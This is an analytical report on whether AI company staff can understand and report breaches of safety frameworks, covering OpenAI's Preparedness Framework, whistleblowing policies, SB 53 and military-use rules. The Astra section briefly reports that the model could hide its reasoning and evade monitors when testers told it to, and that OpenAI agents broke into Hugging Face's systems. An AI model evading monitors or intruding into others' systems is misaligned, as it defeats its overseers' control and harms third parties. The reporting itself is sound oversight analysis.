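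The study found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant actions, including pausing development. All twelve scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would tolerate, often because they relied on words like "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable definitions. Stelling and colleagues concluded that such vagueness makes it hard to predict what a company will do or tell whether it has kept its commitments. They were thinking mainly of outsiders, but an employee with only the public text has the same difficulty.

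The study graded documents, and it acknowledges that a company's practice may differ from its text. It scored whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and the scoring required judgement. Google DeepMind has since issued a new version of its framework. More importantly, the study didn't ask employees what they understood. A company with a low-scoring framework may give its staff excellent internal guidance, and a framework that met all 65 criteria might be too long for most engineers to finish.

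### One clause, word by word

Both frameworks let competitors' behaviour affect how much protection a model needs. A clause in OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its own safeguards, on three conditions, if another developer builds or releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. The table lists each phrase of the clause and what an engineer at OpenAI could settle about it without asking management.

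| OpenAI's wording | Could an engineer settle it alone? |
|---|---|
| "another frontier AI model developer" | Usually. The well-known rivals are obvious, though "frontier" has no sharp edge. |
| "develop or release" | Release, yes. She would rarely know what a rival had built in private. |
| "High or Critical capability" | Partly. The thresholds are written down and she could test a public model, but deciding that it has crossed one takes judgement. |
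| "comparable safeguards" | No. Rivals keep some of their safeguards secret, and "comparable" is a matter of degree. |
| "rigorously confirm" | No. The clause sets no standard of proof and names nobody to apply one. |
| "could adjust accordingly" | She can see that this is a permission and not a duty. The size of the adjustment is for management. |
| "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk" | No. This is a forecast about the whole world. |
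| "publicly acknowledge" | Yes. Either OpenAI has made a public statement or it hasn't. |
| "more protective than the other AI developer" | Rarely. She would need to know both companies' safeguards in detail. |
| "share information to validate this claim" | Partly. She can see whether OpenAI has published something, but not whether it is enough. |

The public acknowledgement is the only condition an employee can check with confidence. If a manager told her that a safeguard was being relaxed because a rival had released a similar model without it, and OpenAI had announced nothing, she would have good grounds to report noncompliance without assessing the risk herself.

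OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers competitors' models when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. It takes into account the risk from those models and any public evidence of how well the other companies protect them. OpenAI does not commit to acknowledging that judgement publicly. So if the engineer saw a weaker safeguard and no announcement, management could answer that it had not adjusted any requirement and had simply found the safeguard sufficient. She could not tell from the text whether that was true.

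There is a reasonable case for the clause. If a dangerous capability is freely available elsewhere, withholding it from OpenAI's customers may achieve little. OpenAI makes roughly this point, noting that a rival's release could limit how much OpenAI's safeguards reduce risk. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival reduces that danger, but the company could still weaken its safeguards whenever a careless competitor did, as long as they remained stronger than the competitor's. Google DeepMind also weighs what other public models can do, and its framework does not require it to announce that it has done so.

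### What happened when a model reached the top threshold

Critical is the highest danger level in OpenAI's framework. In cybersecurity, a model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given a high-level goal. At this level, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. It must also "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

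On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. That day, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller-scale training continued. The company restarted a large run on 28 August.

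OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) formally placed the model at Critical on 1 September and said its safeguards were now sufficient for release. OpenAI released the model two days later.

Journalists gave different accounts of what the framework required. Fortune (2026) wrote that it had committed OpenAI to pausing development once a model reached the threshold. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required. An engineer on Astra would have wanted to know whether the framework required a pause or a slowdown. OpenAI linked the two-week pause to a separate incident, in which its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It said Astra was not involved.

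Whether the rule required a halt in August depends on its wording. OpenAI had said only that it could not rule out Critical capability, and for models that are only forecast to reach that level, the framework requires extra safeguards rather than a halt. By the time of the formal rating, the company may have specified a Critical standard internally, which would have ended any duty to stop. The framework does not require it to publish that standard. The 2025 text sets out detailed security controls only for the High level. In it, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but it did not commit to doing so, and in mid-August 2026 it was still promising a revision.

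OpenAI probably complied with the letter of its framework, and it accepted delays to strengthen its security. But an engineer reading the framework in mid-August could not have worked out whether her work on Astra had to stop. To know that, she needed the company's new security requirements and someone to tell her whether her project met them.

She would also have had trouble with the word "sufficiently". On one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was also better at hiding its reasoning and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. The framework calls for a measure of success for each safeguard but contains no figures, so nobody could use it to tell whether 91.5% was enough.

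OpenAI wrote a much clearer rule that same month. If its monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule specifies who must act, how long they have and what to do if they are still unsure. The teams must still judge what counts as conclusive, but any engineer on call could tell whether they had followed the rule. This suggests that companies can write precise rules for some fast-moving dangers, at least for the immediate response, although they often defend loose wording by saying that AI changes too fast for precise rules.

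### An older promise with a number in it

A commitment can be unclear even when it includes a number. In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work on superalignment, the problem of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had "secured to date". In May 2024, as the team was breaking up, Fortune reported that people familiar with the team's work said it had never received anything close to that share. They also said OpenAI had never clearly defined how to calculate the 20%.

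The method of calculation greatly affects how much computing power the team gets. Suppose a company has secured 100 units a year when it makes such a promise, and its supply then doubles annually to 200, 400 and 800 units. If the promise means a fifth of the original supply in each of the four years, the team gets 80 units in total. If it means a fifth of whatever the company has each year, the team gets 300. If it means a fifth of one year's original supply, spread over the whole period, the team gets 20.

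The words "to date" make the most generous reading less likely, but either of the other two could still be right. It was also unclear who could use the computing power. In July 2024 Sam Altman described the commitment as at least 20% of computing resources for safety work across the entire company. A researcher who had joined the original team could reasonably have thought the promise was to her team. To check whether the company had kept the promise, she would have needed a stated formula and access to the company's computing records.

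### Who explains the commitments to staff

Companies can also assign staff to explain their mission. OpenAI created a Mission Alignment team in 2024 to help employees and the public understand its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. In February 2026 it disbanded the team and gave its members other roles. A company spokesperson described this as routine reorganisation in a fast-moving business.

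That explanation may be true, and the change is weak evidence about whether staff understand OpenAI's safety commitments. Someone can understand the mission without knowing what the Preparedness Framework requires at the Critical level, and other teams may have taken over explaining it. It would be more informative to know who could have told an engineer in August 2026 whether she had to stop work on Astra, and how quickly.

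## Reporting channels and the law

Employees who doubt that a project complies with a safety commitment can ask what the commitment means or report a suspected breach. Asking suits an engineer who is still unsure, since a report implies that somebody may have done wrong. Companies have written far more about reporting than about asking, and the law deals almost entirely with reporting.

### Asking and reporting at Anthropic

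In December 2025, Anthropic published a policy on noncompliance reports, in which employees report that the company may have broken its own safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), describes the process. AIWI is a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry.

Anthropic employees could report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside reporting tool. Reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then Jared Kaplan, or to the company's president if they concerned Kaplan's behaviour. Board members could also use the process, and AIWI thought research partners and outside evaluators probably could too.

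Anthropic stated that the law protects employees from retaliation when they raise such concerns inside the company, but AIWI could not tell which law Anthropic meant. This matters because a company's own promise may be hard to enforce. In its analysis of OpenAI's policy, AIWI warns that an internal policy creates enforceable rights only if it explicitly grants them and the employment contract doesn't take them away.

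The reporting policy covered only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Other misconduct came under policies that Anthropic had not published. The engineer in the invented drone-video case could not have used this process to report a breach of the usage policy unless the job also broke the scaling policy.

Anthropic gave its staff a revised version in February 2026 and published it on 24 March. Anthropic says the new version has more reporting channels, matches version 3.0 of the scaling policy, and adds "a pathway for employees to make informal inquiries about potential RSP violations".

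An engineer who only wants to know whether a fine-tuned model needs new tests now has a way to ask without accusing anyone. How much this helps depends on who answers, how quickly, and whether she gets the answer in writing. Anthropic's review of its first year under the scaling policy found that it had defined the interval between evaluations ambiguously, and the company promised to "proactively clarify policy ambiguities." Questions from staff could help by showing it where the ambiguities are. Staff who ask or report also need to check which version of the policy applied at the time, since Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by 8 July.

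Reports about senior people are a weak point. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave the March version 0 out of 10 on whether complaints about executives have a separate channel, such as a direct line to a board committee, and 5 out of 10 on the independence of whoever receives reports. The Responsible Scaling Officer probably understands the framework better than anyone, but some reports will be about decisions he took part in. California law, described below, can require a company to show certain reports to its directors.

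### OpenAI's two tracks

Under the Raising Concerns Policy of October 2024 (OpenAI, 2024), dedicated staff investigated misconduct, including violations of company policies on the safe development, testing or use of AI. Concerns about "business or policy decisions", including product launches, went instead to the teams responsible for the subject. Employees could go to their manager, human resources or the legal team, or use the anonymous Integrity Line. The policy set no deadlines.

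Its successor, OpenAI (2026), has the same name and is dated 12 January 2026. It adds a category called AI Safety Concerns, which covers any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society. The first example given is "Noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework". Breaking an AI safety policy still counts as misconduct, but now only if the violation was intentional or also broke the law.

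OpenAI handles the two categories differently. For misconduct, it aims to acknowledge a report within two business days. It then checks for conflicts of interest and assigns an investigator, who gathers documents, interviews people and tries to determine whether anyone broke a law or policy. OpenAI updates the person who reported within 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances. It may notify the board's Audit Committee if the allegations are serious.

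When an employee raises an AI Safety Concern, OpenAI's Compliance team consults subject experts and tries to establish whether "the right decision makers" are deciding, or have decided, with sufficient information. The team may conclude that the matter is a business or policy decision that the appropriate people have handled, or it may pass the matter to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation. It sets no deadline for the review, but Compliance tells the employee when it has finished.

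Suppose an engineer reports that OpenAI released a model without tests that the Preparedness Framework requires. She wants to know whether the company broke its framework, but the review could find only that the right people made the decision, which would not answer her question. If someone skipped the tests on purpose, the case could qualify as misconduct and get a full investigation, but she may have no way of knowing whether the omission was deliberate.

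OpenAI argues that it should treat safety concerns separately because they often take a lot of context to evaluate and people can disagree about them in good faith. The category also lets an employee report a danger when nobody has broken a rule, and her concern may reach a board committee. Under the 2024 policy, a concern about a launch went back to the team in charge of that launch. The new policy therefore seems better for someone who thinks a launch is dangerous, but possibly worse for someone who thinks the company has broken its framework.

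OpenAI's policy has no separate route for questions. The company encourages staff to discuss safety in the normal course of work and to go to Compliance or the Integrity Line if they are unsure how to raise something. It advises staff who don't know whether something amounts to misconduct to "tell us anyway". That is good advice, but it means that staff who might only have had a question end up making a report.

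The 2026 text also drops two sentences from the older one. The first prohibited staff from trying to identify an anonymous reporter, and the second asked employees not to investigate on their own. OpenAI now says instead that it cannot access the metadata that would identify anonymous users of the Integrity Line.

### How the policies score

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, scores whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10 on each of 29 criteria. It took most of the criteria from international standards and the EU's whistleblower directive, and added some about AI. The criteria fall into five groups: reporting channels, protection of whistleblowers, investigations, management of the system, and AI safety. The overall score is the average of the five group scores. The table shows selected results from summer 2026, alongside the overall scores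 from winter 2025.

| Score out of 10 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, winter 2025 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Overall, summer 2026 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| Protection for reporting framework violations | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Broad but clear scope | 7 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Acknowledgement within seven days | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
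| Feedback within three months | 0 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Staff training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Measuring whether the system works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Alibaba and Mistral scored 0.5 overall in 2026, and DeepSeek and Z.ai scored zero.

The training criterion covers regular training in how the reporting system works, with extra training for managers and investigators. It doesn't cover the safety framework itself, so Meta's full marks are no evidence that its engineers know what their framework requires. The other companies' zeros may mean only that the institute found no information, because it gives no points in that case. Training is one of five criteria in one of five groups, so a company that went from 0 to 10 on it would gain only 0.4 points overall.

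Meta got a 10 for protecting people who report framework violations, although it told the institute that it was still developing its procedure for reporting noncompliance with its framework. OpenAI's two 10s for meeting deadlines are based on its promises for misconduct reports, but a report about the Preparedness Framework would normally be an AI Safety Concern, which has no deadline. Some low scores are puzzling too, such as OpenAI's 0 for two-way anonymous communication, which its policy says the Integrity Line allows. The overall scores are probably a fair guide to which companies have thought about whistleblowing, but an employee should check the policy itself before relying on any single score.

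A company with a good policy may also fail to follow it in practice. The institute judged Meta's scores reasonable but "undermined by active enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement". Meta had obtained an arbitration ruling that stops a former director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company. She faces a fine of $50,000 for each breach.

### The campaign for publication

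In July 2025 AIWI began a campaign for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. More than 35 signatories joined, including lawyers, academics and former employees of AI companies. AIWI's *AI Companies* asks the companies to publish at least the full policy, including its scope, channels, deadlines and protections. Ideally they would also publish evidence of how well the system works, such as the number of reports, the share that are anonymous, and whether staff know about, understand and trust it.

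AIWI argues that outsiders can't find the gaps in a secret policy and that such policies contain no trade secrets. It notes that companies such as ASML and Heineken already publish theirs. It also says that many insiders it interviewed did not know or understand their company's system. Publication also lets an employee read the policy at home, or show it to a lawyer, without her employer knowing that she is interested.

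The campaign met some opposition. The Information reported that an unnamed company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter. It also reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies had lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that the protections could expose trade secrets.

OpenAI had published its policy in October 2024, before the campaign began, after a scandal over agreements that made departing employees promise not to criticise the company or lose their vested shares. Anthropic followed in December 2025, publishing only the reporting policy that covers its scaling policy. AIWI noted that Anthropic was the first to publish without pressure from a scandal or a regulator, and that four of the six companies it tracked (Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral) still had not published.

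By summer 2026, the Future of Life Institute still found full public whistleblowing policies at only two of nine companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. In the institute's survey of the companies, *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), however, Google chose the answer "Public WB policy", pointed to its code of conduct, and added that it had several internal policies on the subject. The code lists reporting channels and forbids retaliation, but the internal policies remain private. Meta's code of conduct refers to a whistleblower policy that the public cannot access.

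No AI company publishes regular figures on how well its internal reporting system works. Anthropic has come closest by promising to check compliance with its reporting policy through monitoring and internal and external reviews. If it published the results, outsiders could see whether staff use the system, though a low number of reports might mean that breaches are rare or that few staff recognise them.

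### What California law protects

The California Legislature's *SB 53*, which became law in September 2025, gives some company promises legal force. The law applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or started to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as "large" and must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it, so breaking the framework breaks state law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* concludes that any employee may therefore report such a breach to the authorities and be protected from retaliation.

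An employee first has to know whether SB 53 applies to her company. In January 2026 the institute counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. Companies often keep their training figures secret, so staff at other firms might not be able to tell whether the law covers them. An OpenAI employee also has to know which framework has legal force. It seems to be the Frontier Governance Framework, but the company's reporting policy, written several months earlier, mentions the Preparedness Framework. Breaking the Preparedness Framework alone may not violate SB 53.

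Any employee can report a violation of law, including of SB 53, to a government agency, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate it. SB 53 protects employees who report a danger when no law has been broken only if they are "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

The law does not make clear which employees it covers, and a court may have to decide. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that it might cover only the few safety staff who deal with catastrophic risk, or everyone who works on information security. The broader reading is possible because stealing a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, can be a critical safety incident. The law generally does not cover contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models.

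Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed who was eligible for protection. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, written while the bill was still before the legislature, describes a version that would also have protected contractors. That version required a danger of death or serious injury to more than 100 people, while the final law requires more than 50.

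The definition of danger is still hard to meet. Under the text in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable one that could involve either that many casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must also come from a single incident of one of a few kinds, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The Institute for Law & AI contrasts this with New York's existing whistleblower law, which covers significant harm to even one person.

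Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025) sets out a frontier developer's duty to give covered employees clear notice of their rights. The developer can either display a notice at work and tell new and remote staff separately, or send all covered employees a written notice each year and have them acknowledge it. Because the notice is about the right to report, a company could comply fully without ever explaining to its engineers what would count as a breach of its framework.

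Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for covered employees. The company must give the employee who made a report monthly updates on the investigation and its response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone accused in the report. The board of a company that meets the law's thresholds would therefore learn of qualifying reports even if the company's own policy didn't require it. Illinois's SB 315 has matching provisions on the internal channel and monthly updates, according to the Future of Life Institute.

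If a company punishes someone for reporting, she can sue. She must show that her report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. She may recover legal fees, and a court can order the company to stop the punishment while the case continues. The state's own penalty is much weaker, at up to $10,000 per violation, which is negligible for a company with $500 million in revenue.

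Whether to report inside or outside the company is a hard choice. AIWI cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, showing that 95% of the retaliation cases it documented involved people who had reported internally first. A high percentage is expected because most whistleblowers start internally, including about three-quarters of those who received SEC awards. But the figure does suggest that reporting internally is not automatically safe.

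California law does not explicitly protect disclosures to the press. OpenAI's policy allows staff to contact regulators without telling the company, and it lists the California Attorney General's hotline. When it announced the policy, OpenAI (2026) added that revealing trade secrets is still forbidden except in legally protected disclosures. An employee with technical evidence therefore needs to know which disclosures the law protects before sending anything.

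### Europe's rules and the survey example

The EU's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects a wider group than California does. OpenAI's policy has an appendix for EU countries where the company employs at least 50 people. Those protected there include former employees, job applicants, contractors, suppliers and people who help a whistleblower. They can report to the company or to the authorities. The appendix warns that the law protects going public only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent.

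The appendix also covers unclear rules. In the EU, OpenAI protects good-faith reports of potential breaches even "where there is uncertainty about the interpretation, application, or compliance status" of the law. But this concerns EU law, and a company can break a promise in its own framework without breaching the AI Act, so an employee would still have to connect the broken promise to a potential breach of the law.

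Companies can use the EU AI Office's voluntary *Code of Practice* (2025) to demonstrate that they comply with the AI Act. Measure 8.3 of the code bears directly on whether staff understand safety commitments. Under it, companies that sign up to the code's safety chapter agree to promote "a healthy risk culture". Its example indicators include anonymous surveys finding that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels for doing so, and "understand the Signatory's Framework". Others are that leaders clearly communicate the framework to staff, that the company acts on reports, and that it tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year.

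The survey is an example, not a requirement, so a company could promote a healthy risk culture in other ways and never ask its staff what they understand. Measure 8.3 has no test like the one in Measure 8.1, which covers who is responsible for risk and under which a company is presumed to have complied if it adopts all of the specific arrangements described.

Even so, it treats staff understanding of the framework as something a company can measure, which SB 53 does not. The Future of Life Institute also recommends an anonymous survey, in which at least 70% of staff should agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. That would measure only how comfortable staff are speaking up, and people can be comfortable without knowing what the framework requires. Asking staff whether they understand the framework would have a similar weakness, since they might be confident and wrong. It would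 be better to give them short cases and ask whether the framework allows each one.

### Does an unclear rule weaken the protection?

SB 53 protects an employee from retaliation only if she has "reasonable cause to believe" that her information reveals a violation or a sufficiently grave danger. If she can't tell what a rule forbids, she might struggle to show reasonable cause to believe that the company broke it. If so, vague commitments weaken the legal protection of anyone who reports a breach of them.

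The argument is only partly right, because the employee's belief must be reasonable but need not be correct. The Institute for Law & AI notes that people generally consider this standard friendly to whistleblowers. A rule with two plausible meanings could even help her. Suppose the law had applied to Anthropic before the company clarified its ambiguous AI research threshold in April 2026, and an employee had reported a breach based on the meaning the company later ruled out. She would have been wrong, but the company would have had trouble calling her belief unreasonable, because other careful readers had noticed the same ambiguity.

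A company has a much stronger argument that it broke no rule when the rule leaves the decision to management. Suppose a framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently" reduce risk and lets the chief executive decide what is sufficient. Even if an engineer has excellent evidence that the safeguards are poor, the company can argue that it complied if the chief executive considered the matter and judged them sufficient. The law could still protect her for reporting a danger, but only if she is a covered employee and the danger meets the definition of catastrophic risk. A precise rule, such as a ban on release before certain tests, would make the company's defence harder to argue.

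Unclear rules also deter people from reporting. The engineer must decide whether to risk her job without knowing how a judge would later see her belief. The Institute for Law & AI expects that more potential whistleblowers would come forward if they faced less uncertainty. Someone who relied on a plausible reading may say nothing because she doesn't know the law would protect her.

The table compares what an employee must believe under the different rules, and how much an unclear commitment matters under each.

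| Protection | What she must believe | Effect of an unclear commitment |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's policy, AI Safety Concern | Reasonably, that the concern needs more attention | Small, since she need not identify a broken rule |
| OpenAI's policy, misconduct | Reasonably, that misconduct may have occurred | Moderate |
| SB 53, use of the anonymous channel | In good faith, that the information indicates a violation or grave danger | Small |
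| California law, retaliation after reporting a violation | With reasonable cause, that the information reveals a violation | Large if the rule leaves the decision to management |
| SB 53, retaliation after reporting a danger | With reasonable cause, that there is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | Small, but the danger itself is hard to judge |
| OpenAI's EU appendix | In good faith, that there may be a breach of EU law | Small where the law itself is unclear |

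The third and fourth rows show a gap that the Institute for Law & AI has pointed out. An employee needs only good faith to use the anonymous channel, but if the company identifies her and punishes her, SB 53's own protection against retaliation covers her only if she also had reasonable cause. SB 53 does not explicitly forbid the company from trying to identify her, which may not be difficult if few people are eligible to use the channel.

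Company policies are often more generous than the law. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI all said they protect people who report in good faith or with reasonable cause, without requiring certainty. But a policy protects only reports on the subjects it covers, and xAI's answer listed only violations of law. According to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*, a former engineer has since sued xAI in California, claiming that it fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about safety, bias and other risks in its chatbot, Grok. Company policies may also be harder to enforce in court than statutes.

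Lawmakers could protect people who are honestly unsure. Illinois already protects any employee with a "good faith belief" that the employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to health or safety, whether or not it breaks a rule. But a looser standard may bring more mistaken reports, which somebody has to check.

A company can do much of this itself by answering questions in writing. If an engineer asks whether a project needs new tests and the answer is yes, she has strong grounds for a report if the project goes ahead without them. If the answer is no, she will find it harder to claim later that she reasonably believed otherwise, unless she has new facts. Asking also carries a risk under California law, because an employee who doesn't yet believe the company has broken a rule may not qualify for protection when she asks. A company that wants its staff to ask should therefore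 promise not to retaliate against them for questions as well as reports.

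## OpenAI's rules on military use, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI once banned all military use of its models, but by March 2026 it had a contract to run them on the Pentagon's classified networks. Journalists and a former policy researcher have described how staff heard about several of the steps in between, so outsiders can compare the wording of the rules with what employees could have known. Much of the testimony is anonymous, which limits what it can prove.

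### The 2023 ban and Microsoft's Azure service

OpenAI prohibited all military use when Shoker joined in 2021. Its 2023 usage policy still banned any "activity that has high risk of physical harm", including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". An engineer who read that would have concluded that the Pentagon could not use OpenAI's models.

The Pentagon was experimenting with OpenAI's models that year through Azure OpenAI, a service in which Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, sells access to the models from its own cloud. Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban* recounts that WIRED reported the experiments in March 2026, citing unnamed sources. WIRED also reported that most OpenAI employees could not tell whether the ban applied to Azure.

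Both companies say it did not. A Microsoft spokesperson confirmed that the service became available to the US government in 2023 under Microsoft's own terms, but did not say when the Pentagon got access.

That is a plausible legal position, since Microsoft's customers had accepted Microsoft's terms and not OpenAI's. But an employee would not have inferred it from the words "military and warfare", which made very clear what was prohibited but not whom the ban covered. She would have had to read the agreement between the two companies or ask a colleague who had. OpenAI could have made this clear with one more sentence in the policy, as Anthropic's current usage policy does for customers who reach Claude through cloud providers.

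Outsiders were no better informed. In 2023 OpenAI would not tell The Intercept whether it would enforce its ban on military use, even as the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies showed more interest in its products.

### The January 2024 rewrite

On 10 January 2024 OpenAI replaced the policy. The new version included a rule not to "harm yourself or others" and gave developing or using weapons as an example. OpenAI deleted the words "military and warfare" without announcing it. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* made the deletion public. According to WIRED, several employees learned of the change from that article, before leaders addressed it at an all-hands meeting.

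OpenAI said it had rewritten the policy to make it "clearer" and "more readable". Its spokesperson, Niko Felix, told The Intercept that a principle such as "Don't harm others" was "broad yet easily grasped". Felix declined to say whether the principle ruled out all military use, but said that nobody, including a military, could use the technology to develop weapons, injure people, destroy property or break into computer systems. He later added that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

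The new rule was easier to remember than the old one but harder to apply. The old policy would have prohibited an army from using a model to process purchase orders, some of them for ammunition. Under the new one, an engineer has to decide whether that work is too closely connected to weapons. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies military technology, expected the change to let OpenAI support the systems around a weapon as long as it did not help develop the weapon itself.

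A case from February 2026 shows how hard that line is to find. Bloomberg had reported that the Pentagon was using OpenAI's open-source models in a trial of drone swarms, and a spokesperson said the use would have to comply with the usage policy. The model was used to turn spoken commands into digital ones, and Shoker points out that the policy can be read in more than one way here. OpenAI's technology was helping to build a weapon if the model counts as part of that weapon, but not if it counts as a separate translation tool. Even Shoker could not say which reading the company used.

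Staff could also learn little from the new policy about who their military customers were. In August 2024 Microsoft and the data-analysis company Palantir partnered to offer AI services to US defence and intelligence agencies in classified settings. OpenAI's GPT-4 was central to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (2024). An employee who wanted to track such work had to follow announcements from OpenAI's partners as well as from OpenAI.

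### The Anduril deal

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, an American weapons maker, to better detect and defend against hostile drones. OpenAI would train models on Anduril's database of drone threats. This time the company briefed staff internally, and employees could respond in a discussion channel.

Employees raised concerns about the deal at once. The Decoder's *OpenAI leadership defends military use of AI against internal criticism* summarises some of their messages, which The Washington Post saw. Employees doubted that OpenAI could limit the technology to defence against drones, asked what would stop anyone from using it against aircraft with people on board, and wanted more transparency. One accused the company of playing down what it meant to work with a weapons manufacturer, while others supported the deal.

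Leaders replied that the partnership covered only defensive systems and that democratic governments should have access to advanced technology. This explained why they had made the deal, but it was less useful to an employee who wanted to know where the limit was, because "defensive" describes a purpose, and much the same software could help track a drone or a crewed aircraft. Shoker advises the public to pay attention when AI companies insist that their work isn't "offensive". Google made a similar claim in 2018 about its object-detection software for Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme. She thinks such claims may be meant to quiet critics or may come from a real misunderstanding of how people and machines share decisions in war.

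Still, staff were better placed than in January, because they could put questions to their leaders in writing and read one another's. They asked good questions and had noticed what was unclear about the deal.

### The Pentagon agreement of February 2026

OpenAI signed its first large contract with the Pentagon in June 2025, a pilot worth up to $200 million. In February 2026 it put ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for unclassified work, and accepted the phrase "all lawful uses". Albergotti reported that the military would get the same ChatGPT as everyone else, with its usual guardrails, so ChatGPT could still refuse some requests. Some employees favoured the deal because they didn't want to give an advantage to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. Employees who followed the news could therefore have known about the wording more than two weeks before it caused trouble at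 the end of the month.

OpenAI reached its agreement on classified networks in about three days. The Atlantic's *OpenAI is opening the door to government spying* reports that on Thursday 26 February, with Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon close to collapse, Altman sent staff a memo saying he would seek "red lines" against mass domestic surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons. Shoker, relying on press reports, thought a Slack message from Altman to employees was a poor example of candour because it left them "ample room for guesswork".

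*OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026) describes the Friday afternoon all-hands meeting, based on one attendee's account and a summary of the meeting. Besides the assurance that the government would not override a model's refusal, staff heard that OpenAI would choose which models to deploy and where, and would keep them in the cloud. Altman also said the government was willing to write OpenAI's red lines into the contract. Staff were told that the hardest issue for the leadership had been surveillance of foreigners, although the public argument was mostly about surveillance of Americans.

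Altman was still describing a possible deal at that point. A few hours later he announced on X that OpenAI had reached one, so employees had at most one afternoon to object to terms they had only heard described.

On Saturday OpenAI published its three red lines with an extract from the contract, and staff could compare them for the first time. As with autonomous weapons, the contract prohibits less than the red line on high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" scores. The red line rules out all such decisions, while the contract rules out only those that "require approval by a human decisionmaker" under existing law, regulation or department policy.

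Leo Gao, who works on alignment at OpenAI, wrote on X that the company had agreed to "all lawful purposes" and then added "window dressing", according to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (Kahn, 2026). Boaz Barak, a colleague who also works on safety, reasonably argued in OpenAI's defense that technology companies always depend somewhat on how the Pentagon interprets a contract, so technical safeguards deserve more weight. Katrina Mulligan, the head of national security partnerships, also defended the company, saying that usage policies alone were "not a guarantee of anything". Gao and Barak seem to have understood the published text equally well but disagreed about how much it mattered.

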